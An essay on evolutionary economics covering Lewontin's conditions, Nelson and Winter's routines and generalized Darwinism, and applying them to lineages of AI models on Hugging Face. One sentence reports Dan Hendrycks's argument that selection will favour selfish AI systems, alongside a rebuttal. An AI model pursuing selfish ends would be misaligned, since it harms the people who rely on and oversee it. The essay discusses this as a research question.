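# Evolutionary economics of firms, routines and technologies as precedents for AI evolution

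## What evolution means for firms, technologies and AI models

Evolutionary economics studies how firms, their methods and their products change over time, treating them like populations in biology. A population here is a set of comparable things that vary and either compete or are copied. Economists and scholars of technology have argued since the 1950s about how seriously to take this comparison. Some hold that variation, inheritance and selection act on firms as literally as they do on organisms. Others think the comparison fails once engineers design things on purpose. AI models are a new case for this debate, because developers now make hundreds of thousands of them from earlier models.

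Intel's factories show what biological terms have to cover when applied to firms. The company once had half a dozen large plants that nominally ran the same technology. But each plant manager had sole control, and the plants differed in their equipment and in their recipes, the settings for each step in making a chip. Former chairman Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing at the time, recalled in a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), that moving a product from one plant to another was next to impossible. He told 21 senior managers that every factory would from then on use the same recipe on the same machines, and that he could outvote them all. Intel's plants came to share even their paint and floor tiles. According to Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, a page for investors, the company transfers each new process identically from a central development plant to the factories,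 which then improve it jointly.

A new Intel plant inherits a recipe and a way of running it. The old plants varied in both until Barrett's order removed nearly all the differences. Selection is harder to find, because one executive chose the recipe for every plant at once, rather than a recipe winning because its plant sold more chips. Closer copying between plants also left fewer differences to select among. Intel as a whole did face market pressure from Japanese firms, which were underselling it in the mid-1980s, but it responded by changing itself. Its executives toured Japanese factories for about two years and then trained the whole company in statistical process control. Students of evolution call this horizontal transfer, because the methods passed between contemporaries, neither of which descended from the other.

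### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for evolution by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. The members of a population differ in form or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in success).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

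The population changes as long as all three conditions hold. The conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin wrote that cultural inheritance would serve as well. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still satisfy the conditions if one divides faster, because its share of the population keeps rising.

Even molecules can pass the test. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and one of these resisted a substance that slows the copying. With that substance in the tube, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the two start in equal numbers, then after 8.2 minutes the original has doubled twice and the mutant about four times, so the mutant's share has risen from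 half to roughly four fifths. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, because a trait's success depends on the surroundings.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith clarified the wording by pointing out that reproductive success itself need not be inherited. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Lewontin's own later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, so quite inaccurate copying can be enough.

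Godfrey-Smith remarked that variation need not be random and that evolutionary theory draws no important line between natural and artificial selection. A population can therefore count as evolving even if engineers design its variants and customers choose among them. But he added that selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is already directed towards what works. Much of the debate about firms and technologies is over how much less it explains.

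The conditions are therefore easy to meet in theory. Lewontin himself found it remarkable that biologists so widely accepted selection among units other than the individual organism when they had so little direct evidence of it.

### More Darwinian and less Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith responded to the low bar by treating the matter as one of degree. His 2009 book places populations in a space with several dimensions, as O'Connor (2012) explains in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The paradigm cases, which can build up new and useful structures, sit in one corner of this space, and populations that meet the conditions only minimally or marginally sit elsewhere. Three dimensions matter most, and Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) describe in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* what goes wrong when a population scores very low on each.

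Copying fidelity is how much of the original survives one act of copying. If it is very low, copying errors destroy improvements faster than they can accumulate. Continuity means that small changes have small effects. Without it, gradual improvement can't lead to a good design, and the population gets stuck with a poor one. Chip making seems to have little continuity, judging by Barrett's plants, where differences within nominally the same technology were enough to stop a product from moving between plants. The remaining dimension is how far success depends on a thing's own character. O'Connor contrasts the length of an animal's limbs, which is part of its character, with a stroke of lightning, which is not. When success depends on luck, shares change only by random drift. Examples of such luck are a shop that prospers because a flood closed its competitor and an AI model that people download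 because it happened to be at the top of a list.

Godfrey-Smith also includes the abundance of variation and the strength of competition in his list, which he says is incomplete. A population can gain on one dimension and lose on another, as Intel's plants did when they gave up variation for copying fidelity.

All of this is hard to measure. O'Connor imagines one population in which changes have moderately smooth effects everywhere, and another in which half of all possible changes do nothing and the other half have wild effects. Both could have the same average continuity, though they would evolve quite differently. Fidelity has the same problem, since some traits of a thing may be passed on more accurately than others. In reply, Godfrey-Smith settled for "high" and "low" where numbers fail, and offered the space as an aid to thinking. That seems the right way to use it for firms.

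### Changing shares and changing members

Suppose an industry has ten plants of equal size. Five produce 60 good chips per hundred and five produce 80, so the average is 70. If the five weaker plants close, the average rises to 80, though no plant has improved. The average would also reach 80 if the weaker plants stayed open and learned the stronger plants' methods. Only the closures are selection, in which a population changes because some members' traits make them grow, survive or serve as templates for copies more than others. Improvement by the members themselves is learning within units, as in Intel's recovery between 1985 and 1990. Both can produce the same industry-wide figures, so crediting "the market" with an improvement requires tracking individual firms.

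Closures raise a further difficulty because they involve no reproduction. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another, changing their shares before any individual has offspring. He largely accepts the view that such culling is part of evolution by natural selection but is not enough on its own. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, also treat empires and human societies as marginal cases because they grow without distinct births. Firms look similar, since they mostly grow or shrink.

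Economists who want to keep the theory can get round this problem by distinguishing replicators from interactors. A replicator is a thing whose structure passes into copies, such as a gene or, in the view Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made famous in 1982, a routine, meaning a regular way in which an organisation does something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as a thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole. An interactor's success determines how far its replicators spread. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) treats the firm as an interactor, so a firm such as Intel doesn't need to reproduce as long as its routines are copied.

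### AI models as a population

An AI model can be treated here as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to its input. A computer can copy this file exactly, whereas no firm can copy its routines perfectly. Variation arises when someone trains a new model or alters an old one.

Developers train a base model from scratch and make a derivative model by modifying or combining existing ones. Fine-tuning continues the training on further data. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on a smaller machine. An adapter is a component added to the model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the offspring. These methods are popular largely because they are cheap. *Model Merging*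 (2026) recounts that fine-tuning a large model is far cheaper than training a comparable one. Merging can take little more than choosing how much of each parent to use.

A lineage is a line of descent from an ancestor to later versions, and much of the lineage of AI models is on record. Hugging Face is the largest public site for open models, those whose weights anyone can download. Its *Model Cards* instructs people who upload a derivative to name the base model, or to list two or more base models if the derivative is a merge. But the record has gaps. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorted models by descent and had to put base models in the same class as models whose parentage was missing or incomplete.

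Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used such records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. Reproduction was very uneven in the tree that starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The model had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, yet the family had reached 146 derivatives over five generations.

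Fine-tuned models meet the condition of heredity, at least in their descriptive labels and documentation. Laufer and colleagues compared these and found that members of one family resemble each other much more than random pairs do, which is all that the comparative test requires. They also found that two models with the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, so developers must be changing their derivatives in common directions, for instance from many languages towards English alone. O'Connor's worry about single scores applies here too, since the stated licence changed in 15 per cent of parent-child pairs and the stated task in 23 per cent. All this evidence comes from what people wrote about the models, which can change much more or much less than the weights do.

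A large population of models descends from relatively few ancestors. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site held more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025, while Lambert and Brand (2026) count about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation of the open ecosystem. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 of them and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site that August, growing by 180 to 210 a day, as Constellation Research reported. The figures need not conflict, because Alibaba was describing its whole "ecosystem" and Hugging Face a single site, but a twofold difference is a reason for caution about any argument that rests on counting derivatives. Results also depend on which models are counted. *Model Merging* reports that merges made up roughly 30 per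 cent of one public leaderboard, whereas Laufer and colleagues found them much rarer than other derivatives on the site as a whole.

Many leading models are closed, meaning their makers keep the weights and sell access. Outsiders cannot derive new models from those weights, and the laboratory decides which models to develop and which to retire. If it trains the next model from scratch, that model inherits data, code and know-how but no weights, much as in a chip plant.

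A retired AI model, unlike an extinct species, can come back unchanged. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Models still compete for scarce resources. The cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new releases, according to its *Model deprecations*.

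### Why firms and technologies are the nearest precedents, and where the positions part

Managers design factories, and engineers design products, software and AI models, for a purpose, whereas animals do not design their young. People copy what they believe works, often from a competitor, and customers then choose whether to buy the result. Firms and technologies share these features with AI models, and they have existed long enough for researchers to have followed many of them from start to finish. The match is imperfect, most obviously because a routine depends partly on employees' unwritten know-how, while a model's weights are stored in a file.

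Disputes over these precedents begin with what it means to call them Darwinian. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* observes that one can always define the word to include a favourite case. The question is whether doing so teaches anyone anything. Generalized Darwinists answer that the principles apply literally to social change and help researchers decide what to look for. Their critics doubt that firms contain anything similar enough to a gene.

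Many of the remaining questions are empirical. One is how accurately people copy routines. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* argues that lasting culture does not by itself show that people transmit it faithfully, so the survival of a practice is weak evidence of accurate copying. Another question is how much of an industry's improvement comes from better firms displacing worse ones, and how much from firms learning. It is also unclear whether technologies descend in separate lines, or whether designers borrow across lines so freely that a family tree misrepresents them. Other open questions are why some populations settle on one design, and whether a product evolves more easily if engineers can change one part without changing the rest.

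All of these depend on how much designers can foresee. The less they know in advance about what will work, the more selection may shape the outcome. The same uncertainty applies to AI. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour selfish systems, while Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent direction makes the process much less Darwinian than he supposes.

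## Routines as what firms inherit

Economists turned to natural selection in the 1950s because textbook theory has firms choose whatever maximises their profit, but managers can't know in advance which choice that is. Alchian (1950) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that an action taken under uncertainty has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different actions overlap. If one investment has the higher average return and another the narrower spread, it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum, so telling a firm to maximise profit doesn't tell it which to choose.

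Armen Alchian argued that the market selects for profit, so firms that make one survive whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving, without assuming that any of them chose wisely. Similarly, if wages rise and every employer says he never adjusts his workforce, firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average use of labour will fall.

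Luck can explain even long success. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's age therefore does not prove good management unless we know how many firms started.

### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's objection

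Alchian held that firms need positive profits, not maximum profits, to survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also doubted that firms would converge on the best possible behaviour, since the market can select only from what firms try. He is often remembered for a stronger claim, which Milton Friedman made in 1953. Friedman argued that firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, because those that happen to follow it gain resources and expand, while the rest shrink. How managers make decisions would then hardly matter. *Special Issue Introduction* calls this the extreme form of the logic of economic selection. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim Alchian's article as support.

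Sidney Winter thought that Friedman's claim needed proof. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls examining it in a dissertation he began at Yale in 1959. He built simple formal models of an industry under selection and found that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

One such assumption is that successful behaviour persists. Suppose every firm in an industry sets its price by tossing a coin, and the half that choose the most profitable price this year grow. If every firm tosses again next year, the firms that grew are no more likely than the others to choose the right price, so their growth does not improve the industry's pricing. Selection can improve an industry's behaviour only if firms keep doing what made them profitable as they expand. Even then, their expansion may change prices and wages so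 much that the behaviour is no longer the best.

### What a routine does

Research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology gave Winter a candidate for what persists in firms. Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon had observed firms directly and concluded that firms set prices and output by standard procedures, without comparing all the alternatives each time. Winter saw that the Carnegie group had a realistic account of the firm but no model of the market around it. His own market model used unrealistic firms, chosen for convenience. He and Richard Nelson, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, combined the two approaches in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982), which replaced maximisation with routines.

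*Skills*, the book's fourth chapter, begins with individuals. A skill is a smooth sequence of actions that usually works in its normal setting. Each step triggers the next, and the performer makes many small choices without noticing them. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning the performer can't fully put it into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping extra air in their lungs, but most don't know this. A student pilot can spend a few minutes memorising a paragraph on how to land a plane and still be unable to land one. Tacitness is a matter of degree, however, and in emergencies people without a pilot's skills have landed small planes by following radio instructions.

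Nelson and Winter treated routines as the organisational counterpart of skills, and their fifth chapter explains why firms hold on to them. A firm stores its knowledge by using it, which AcaWiki's *An evolutionary theory of economic change* summarises as "remember by doing". A manual would not be enough, just as reading a paragraph on landing a plane does not enable someone to land one. A routine is also a truce between employees and managers, whose interests conflict, so any change risks reopening old quarrels.

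A routine can also be a template to copy. A firm that opens a second plant can copy the first, as Intel did when it made its factories identical. Copying is harder for a competitor, which may see little more than the finished product.

A firm keeps its routines while results are good enough and looks for better ones when results disappoint. Large firms usually begin the search close to the problem. Winter explains that if the people there can't solve it, they pass it up through the layers of management, and as a last resort to the chief executive. The firm may develop a new routine or imitate another firm's.

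Profitable firms invest and expand, so their routines govern a growing part of the industry's output. All three of Lewontin's conditions have a counterpart here. Firms differ in their routines, those with better routines grow faster, and each firm resembles itself from one year to the next. Alchian had treated imitation between firms as the counterpart of heredity. For Nelson and Winter, the counterpart was mainly the persistence of routines within a firm. This answers Winter's objection to Friedman, because the routines that earned the profit are still in use after the firm has grown.

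### A model of growth without maximisation

Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms to test whether it would behave realistically. They compared the results with US data from 1909 to 1949, which the economist Robert Solow had used in 1957 to show that capital accumulation alone could not explain rising output per worker.

Three numbers describe each firm in the model: the labour it needs per unit of output, the capital it needs per unit of output, and the capital it owns. The first two make up its technique, which plays the part of its routine. All firms make the same product at full capacity, and their combined demand for labour affects the wage they all pay. In each period the model then applies these rules:

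1. A firm whose return on capital exceeds a target keeps its technique.
2. A firm below the target searches. It may innovate, in which case it is more likely to find techniques similar to its own, or imitate, in which case it is more likely to find techniques that are already widespread.
3. It adopts what it finds only if this looks more profitable at the current wage.
4. Its capital grows by the profit left over after dividends and wear, or shrinks if the profit does not cover them.

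An invented example shows how the rules work together. A firm owns 200 units of capital and needs 2 units of capital and 0.5 units of labour for each unit of output, so it makes 100 units. If the price and the wage are both 1, wages cost 50, profit is 50 and the return on capital is 25 per cent. Other firms then expand and push the wage up to 1.4, which raises the wage bill to 70 and cuts the return to 15 per cent. If the firm's target return is 16 per cent, it starts to search. If it finds a technique that needs only 0.4 units of labour per unit of output, its wage bill falls to 56 and its return rises to 22 per cent. If dividends and wear take 20 of the profit, the firm has 24 left to invest and its capital grows by 12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the old technique.

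In the simulated economies, output per worker, capital per worker and wages all rose at rates broadly similar to the American ones. As wages rose, labour-saving techniques passed the profitability test more often, and firms gradually shifted towards them without calculating the best mix of labour and capital. A standard production function, the textbook formula relating output to labour and capital, fitted the simulated totals very closely, although the model contained no such function.

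So one can explain this growth record without assuming that firms maximise profit. But the textbook theory fits the same record, so the fit doesn't show that the evolutionary explanation is true. Winter himself complains that economists count findings as successes for the textbook theory when the findings can't distinguish it from its rivals. The simulation should be judged by the same standard. As with the ten plants, one also can't separate selection from learning in the totals, because the model includes both.

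### How fast selection works

It is easier to see what selection contributes if one switches off search. Suppose every firm keeps its routine and reinvests the same fraction of its profits. A firm's capital then grows in proportion to its rate of profit, the industry's capital grows in proportion to the average rate, and the firm's share changes according to the difference:

dsᵢ/dt = a·sᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

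- sᵢ is the market share of firm i, or of all the firms that use routine i.
- dsᵢ/dt is the speed at which that share is changing at time t.
- fᵢ is the firm's fitness, which here means its rate of profit.
- f̄ is the average fitness in the market, with each firm weighted by its share.
- a is a constant for how strongly fitness affects growth, here the fraction of profits that firms reinvest.

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types of organism. It treats a firm's share of capital as its share of the market, which is correct if all firms produce the same output per unit of capital.

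If a routine starts with 10 per cent of the market and grows 10 per cent a year faster than its only rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a tenth each year. After ten years the ratio is about 2.6 to 9. The routine's market share is 22 per cent after ten years, 50 per cent after about 23 and 90 per cent after about 46.

That is slow for such a large advantage. If firms reinvest half their profits, a firm needs a profit rate about 19 percentage points higher than its rivals' to grow 10 per cent a year faster. With a lead of 5 points, the better routine would take about 88 years to go from a tenth of the market to half, and few industries stay unchanged for that long. A good routine can spread much faster if investors put in outside money. Competitors may also copy it, though this is learning rather than selection.

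The equation also implies that average fitness rises at a rate of *a* times the variance of fitness, which measures how widely the firms in the market differ. Selection eventually eliminates this variance. In the example, improvement is fastest when each routine has half the market, and it stops once the better one has taken over. Any further progress has to come from search, which is why Nelson and Winter's theory needs both selection and search.

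### Does the theory need routines?

The replicator equation has no term for routines and requires only that some firms keep growing faster than others. On this basis, the economist Nicolai Foss argues in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006) that an evolutionary theory does not need routines, only firms that adjust slowly. Routines can slow adjustment, but so can deadlock between rival groups inside the firm or bias among managers. Foss suspects that evolutionary economists hold on to routines because they believe they must have an equivalent of the gene.

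Routines, the supposed genes of firms, are also hard to define. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, complain that after two decades of work it was still unclear whether a routine was a habit of thought or of action, and whether it belonged to individuals or to the whole organisation. Nelson and Winter's routines are partly unspoken and belong to the firm as a whole, unlike the Carnegie group's standard procedures, which were explicit rules that somebody designed. Felin and Foss consider the step from a person's skill to a firm's routine only a metaphor. Vromen (2004), in *Routines, genes and program-based behaviour*, allows that routines may run smoothly because individual members behave like programs, but he considers this much weaker than the claim that routines determine what a firm does.

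In a comment on Foss's article, the economist Peter Klein asked how anyone could test for routines. To find out how much a brand matters, one could in principle replace the entire workforce, keep the brand and see whether the firm performs as before. The same experiment fails for routines, because they are supposed to exist beyond any individual and yet would leave with the staff. Another commenter, Brayden King, replied with the example of McDonald's, where employees come and go quickly but the quality stays consistent, down to the amount of ketchup on a bun. This turnover is close to Klein's experiment with the workers replaced a few at a time, and the consistent quality is good evidence that a way of working can outlast the people who do it. But rules about ketchup are explicit, so the example supports the Carnegie kind of routine better than the tacit kind.

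For the tacit kind, Winter relies on psychology. He cites a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan in which pairs of people practised a cooperative game. How fast they became with practice depended on the form in which they met the problem as well as on its logical structure. This is what one would expect of people acting from habit, since fully rational players would treat logically identical problems alike. Winter concludes that a group's routine is built from individual habits that cue one another, which gives the metaphor a mechanism, at least for groups of two. He also says the critics never engaged with the book's chapter on individuals.

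Foss is right about market shares, because any lasting difference between firms is enough to explain how they shift. But slow adjustment only explains why a firm stays as it is, not why a new plant resembles an old one or why a method spreads to a competitor. Those require something to be copied. The theory therefore needs routines, or something similar, only if it is about inheritance and not just about which firms grow. In that case, the vagueness of the term "routine" becomes a serious problem.

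### Where the programme succeeded

Nelson and Winter wrote their book for economists, but Winter reports that it had more influence on strategic management, organisation theory and the study of technology than on economics proper. A 1997 article by David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen, which asked how firms renew their abilities, had 22,377 citations when Winter checked. His example of a firm that does this is Intel, which brought out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months. Although each generation was new to the world, Intel was largely familiar with the work of producing it. Critics replied that the idea is circular if the only evidence that a firm can renew its abilities is that it adapted successfully, and Winter accepts that the usual definition invites this criticism.

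Winter blames the neglect by economists on a tradition, going back to Friedman, of treating the inner workings of firms as a detail that theory can ignore, while Foss blames it on the chapters on skills and routines. Nelson later grew wary of the Darwinian vocabulary.

Winter also admits a gap in the programme's own models. Some represent how an organisation solves problems and learns, while others represent competition between firms whose routines the researcher has largely written in advance. The two kinds of model remain, in his words, "weakly joined", so the firms in the competition models are less intelligent than those in the learning models.

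## The case for generalized Darwinism

Anyone who claims that firms inherit routines has to say what a routine is and what counts as copying one. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson and the management scholar Thorbjørn Knudsen have tried to do this with definitions from the philosophy of biology. Their position is generalized Darwinism, the view that the principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply literally to social as well as biological change.

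The idea goes back to Darwin, who suggested that natural selection acts on the elements of language and on tribes. The economist Thorstein Veblen applied it to social institutions in 1899, but it never became popular among social scientists. In 2024 Hodgson argued that the label "Social Darwinism", which critics attached to various opponents, had closed off discussion of whether biology could help explain society.

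### Generalization rather than analogy

*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) treats the application of Darwinian principles to firms as a generalization rather than an analogy, so the fact that firms have no DNA is not an objection to it. An analogy starts from one domain and looks for similarities in another. The paper gives the example of the Phillips Machine, which used water in transparent tubes to represent money flowing through an economy. Every difference between money and water is a flaw in that comparison. A generalization covers many different things and treats none of them as the standard. The laws of motion, for example, apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite their differences.

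The philosopher David Hull, a co-author, had already observed that biology itself is varied. Some plants grow from seed while others send up suckers from their roots, and the immune system selects among cells within a single body. Hull thought any principles broad enough to cover all this would also cover social change.

The principles are meant for what the co-authors call complex population systems. Their members vary, can perish, compete for locally scarce resources, and can keep and pass on solutions to problems they have met. Lewontin's conditions then become questions about where the variety comes from, how members pass on their solutions, and why some last longer or produce more copies than others.

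This argument is hard to fault, partly because it assumes much of what it concludes. If members can by definition pass on solutions, inheritance follows. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that only empirical research can settle whether firms pass on solutions accurately enough to matter.

The principles also explain little by themselves. Natural selection alone doesn't explain why some birds are dull and others colourful. We also need to know that dull feathers hide a bird from predators, or that bright ones attract mates. Likewise, saying that a routine spread by selection doesn't establish whether the firms using it grew or their competitors copied it. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, therefore call the principles necessary but never sufficient.

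### What counts as a replicator

Godfrey-Smith proposed a definition of copying in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000). Y is a replicate of X if and only if:

1. X and Y are similar in some relevant respects, and
2. X helped to cause Y in a way that accounts for the similarity.

Robert Aunger, building on work by Dan Sperber, set four conditions:

- **Causation:** the source helps to produce the copy.
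- **Similarity:** the copy is like the source in relevant respects.
- **Information transfer:** the information that makes the copy similar comes from that source.
- **Duplication:** one thing gives rise to two or more.

Hodgson and Knudsen apply both definitions to habits and routines. They use "habit" to mean a person's acquired disposition to act in a certain way in a certain situation. A routine, as in Winter's account, depends on several people's habits cueing one another. Both exist even when nobody is using them, so a firm that closes at weekends still has its routines on Saturday.

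Suppose a cook habitually repeats each order aloud. A new cook hears this, does the same, and after a few weeks does it without thinking. The first cook's habit helped to cause the second's, and both cooks now repeat orders. The new cook got the idea from the first, and two people have the habit where one did before. The example meets all four of Aunger's conditions and both of Godfrey-Smith's.

A routine in the same restaurant might start with the waiter calling out an order. The cook repeats it, the waiter corrects any mistake, and the cook starts work. If the owner opens a second restaurant and sends experienced staff to train the new team, the routine there meets the same conditions. The new routine would not exist without the original, it runs in the same way, the staff learned it from the first restaurant, and both restaurants now have it. Copying the cook's habit alone would not reproduce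 the routine, which depends on how the waiter and the cook respond to each other, so Hodgson and Knudsen count routines as replicators in their own right. They suspect that organisations are worse at imitation than people are, because humans have had millions of years to evolve the ability.

The information-transfer condition distinguishes inheritance from contagion. Laughter spreading round a room is contagion, because people copy the laughing but could all laugh already. A fashion may count as inheritance if it changes what people are disposed to wear. The similarity condition is less helpful because neither definition specifies which similarities matter, a question Intel avoided by copying everything, including the paint.

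Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge that habits also differ from genes in how they are copied. A cell copies the DNA itself, but nobody can copy the connections in the first cook's brain. The newcomer copies what the cook does and forms a habit that may have quite a different basis in the brain. The two habits need only produce similar behaviour.

This makes copying less reliable. If the cook repeats only complicated orders, a newcomer who starts on a busy evening may conclude that cooks repeat every order. The newcomer may also pick up gestures unrelated to the habit. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that too many of these errors would prevent selection from improving anything. They expect incentives and conformity pressure to correct many of them, but they don't expect habits to be copied nearly as accurately as genes.

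Another difficulty is that a photocopied page also meets all these conditions. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore singled out a narrower class, generative replicators, in their 2010 book *Darwin's Conjecture* and related papers. Generative replicators must still meet the conditions of causation, similarity and information transfer. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011) explain in *Underqualified* that they must also carry a mechanism that turns signals from the environment into instructions for developing their host.

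A gene has such a mechanism, but a photocopied page does not, and neither does a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. The cook's habit qualifies because it turns a signal, the order, into an action, and the restaurant's routine does the same for a whole team. The firm develops under these instructions. It might still count as a replicator in the broad sense if it set up a second firm like itself, but Hodgson and Knudsen left that question aside in 2004 and gave firms a different role in their theory.

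### Why the firm is the interactor

The definition of an interactor as a cohesive whole, whose dealings with its environment make some replicators spread more than others, comes from Hull. Hodgson and Knudsen tried to make "cohesive" exact. They write *p*ᵢ,ⱼ for the probability that *i* perishes if *j* perishes, and ε for a small positive number. An interactor *w* with a set *R* of component replicators must then meet at least four conditions:

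1. *p*ᵣ,𝓌 ≥ 1 − ε for every replicator *r* in *R*. If the whole perishes, its replicators almost certainly perish too.
2. Every *r* is part of *w* and meets the outside world through it.
3. *p*ₓ,𝓌 < ε and *p*𝓌,ₓ < ε for every replicator or interactor *x* outside *R*. The whole and any outsider can almost certainly survive each other's end.
4. The properties of *w* determine how many successors its replicators can expect in a given environment.

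If the restaurant company goes bankrupt and its staff scatter, its routines disappear, as the first condition requires. The cook takes his habit to his next job, so habits are components of the person and not of the firm. The routines meet the second condition because customers and suppliers deal with the company, which is a single legal person. The third condition usually holds because employees and other firms survive the bankruptcy. The fourth holds because a profitable company opens more restaurants and attracts imitators, which multiplies its routines.

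A team inside a company usually fails the third condition, since it dissolves when the company does. Takeovers complicate this, because an acquired team may survive inside the buyer. Hodgson and Knudsen respond by counting a firm as dead only when it has lost all its structure. They add that acquired routines seldom survive intact.

The third condition may be too strict. A small supplier that sells everything to one carmaker would probably fail if the carmaker did, so it would not count as an interactor, even though it competes for orders like any other firm. Hodgson and Knudsen claim only that firms are typically interactors. Even supporters of generalized Darwinism disagree about what the replicators and interactors are. Aldrich and colleagues report that three of the six co-authors treat routines as replicators and firms as interactors, while others, including Hull and the economic historian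 Joel Mokyr, prefer ideas as the replicators.

### Inheriting what a firm has learned

Nelson and Winter, among many others, described economic change as Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. The word usually means that acquired traits are inherited, as if giraffes that stretched their necks had longer-necked young. It seems to suit firms, which can improve a routine and then pass on the improvement.

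Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, imagine a planet where animals inherit acquired traits. If animals inherited every acquired trait, a giraffe calf would have a neck as long as its mother's and would not fit in her womb. It would also inherit her rheumatism and failing eyesight. Most accidental changes to a body are injuries, so something has to stop the damage from building up over generations, and Hodgson and Knudsen argue that only natural selection can.

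Lamarckian inheritance would therefore need selection as well, and Darwin accepted both. The true opposite of Lamarckism is the biologist August Weismann's doctrine that organisms can't inherit acquired traits. The same reasoning applies to firms, which learn bad practices as well as good ones. A factory that falls behind schedule, for example, may learn to skip safety checks. The fact that firms pass on what they learn doesn't explain why some lessons spread and others die out.

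They also doubt that the word "Lamarckian" fits social change at all. Hodgson points out in his 2011 note *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* that nobody speaks of Lamarckian inheritance when a dog catches fleas and passes them to another dog. The term makes sense only if an acquired trait changes the animal's own replicators, which then pass to its offspring.

Suppose the cook starts adding the table number when he repeats an order, and this becomes part of his habit. His behaviour has changed his habit, which is the replicator, and this is the distinctive Lamarckian step. But the newcomer copies what the cook does and could have copied it before it became a habit, so the copying does not depend on this step. Hodgson and Knudsen call the step a "causal cul-de-sac". In 2004 they had written that people could inherit acquired traits through habits. By 2011 Hodgson described the label "Lamarckian"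 as misleading rather than strictly wrong.

The cul-de-sac argument is slightly overstated. A habit makes the cook repeat the new behaviour every day, so others have many more chances to copy it. Winter found this kind of persistence missing from Friedman's argument.

AI models come closer to Lamarckian inheritance than cooks do. A developer can score a model's answers and train it to give more of the kind that scored well. The model's behaviour thus leads to changes in its weights, and anyone who copies the weights gets those changes directly. Selection still matters, because further training can make a model worse, and someone has to discard the failures.

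### Deliberate choice as part of selection

Critics often object that Darwinian evolution is blind, whereas managers plan. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that Darwin credited even animals with some power of reasoning. Darwinism requires only that intentions have causes, such as instincts, habits and experience, which researchers should try to explain.

They also separate the creation of new variants, which people may plan, from the test of those variants in the world. Foresight is useful to the extent that it rests on knowledge that has already proved reliable. The psychologist Donald Campbell called genuine novelties blind in the limited sense that nobody can yet know how likely they are to succeed.

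The economist John Commons held that institutions evolve by artificial selection, like livestock under a breeder, rather than by natural selection. But Darwin used breeders to explain natural selection, and Hodgson and Knudsen, like Godfrey-Smith, see no important line between artificial and natural selection. Their definition of selection requires only that the traits of a population's members, in their particular environment, determine which kinds become more common. The breeder is part of that environment. A full explanation would also cover why breeders prefer some animals to others. Competition also tests such choices, since a firm that selects its methods badly may lose to one that selects them well.

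By this definition, even Barrett's order at Intel counts as selection, provided that he chose the recipe for its merits. Campbell used the term vicarious selection for cases like this, where managers choose the routines they think are efficient instead of waiting for the market to select them. The definition is broad enough to answer the objection about planning, but it makes the label "Darwinian" less informative, because the label applies whether a change came from a bankruptcy or a manager's decision.

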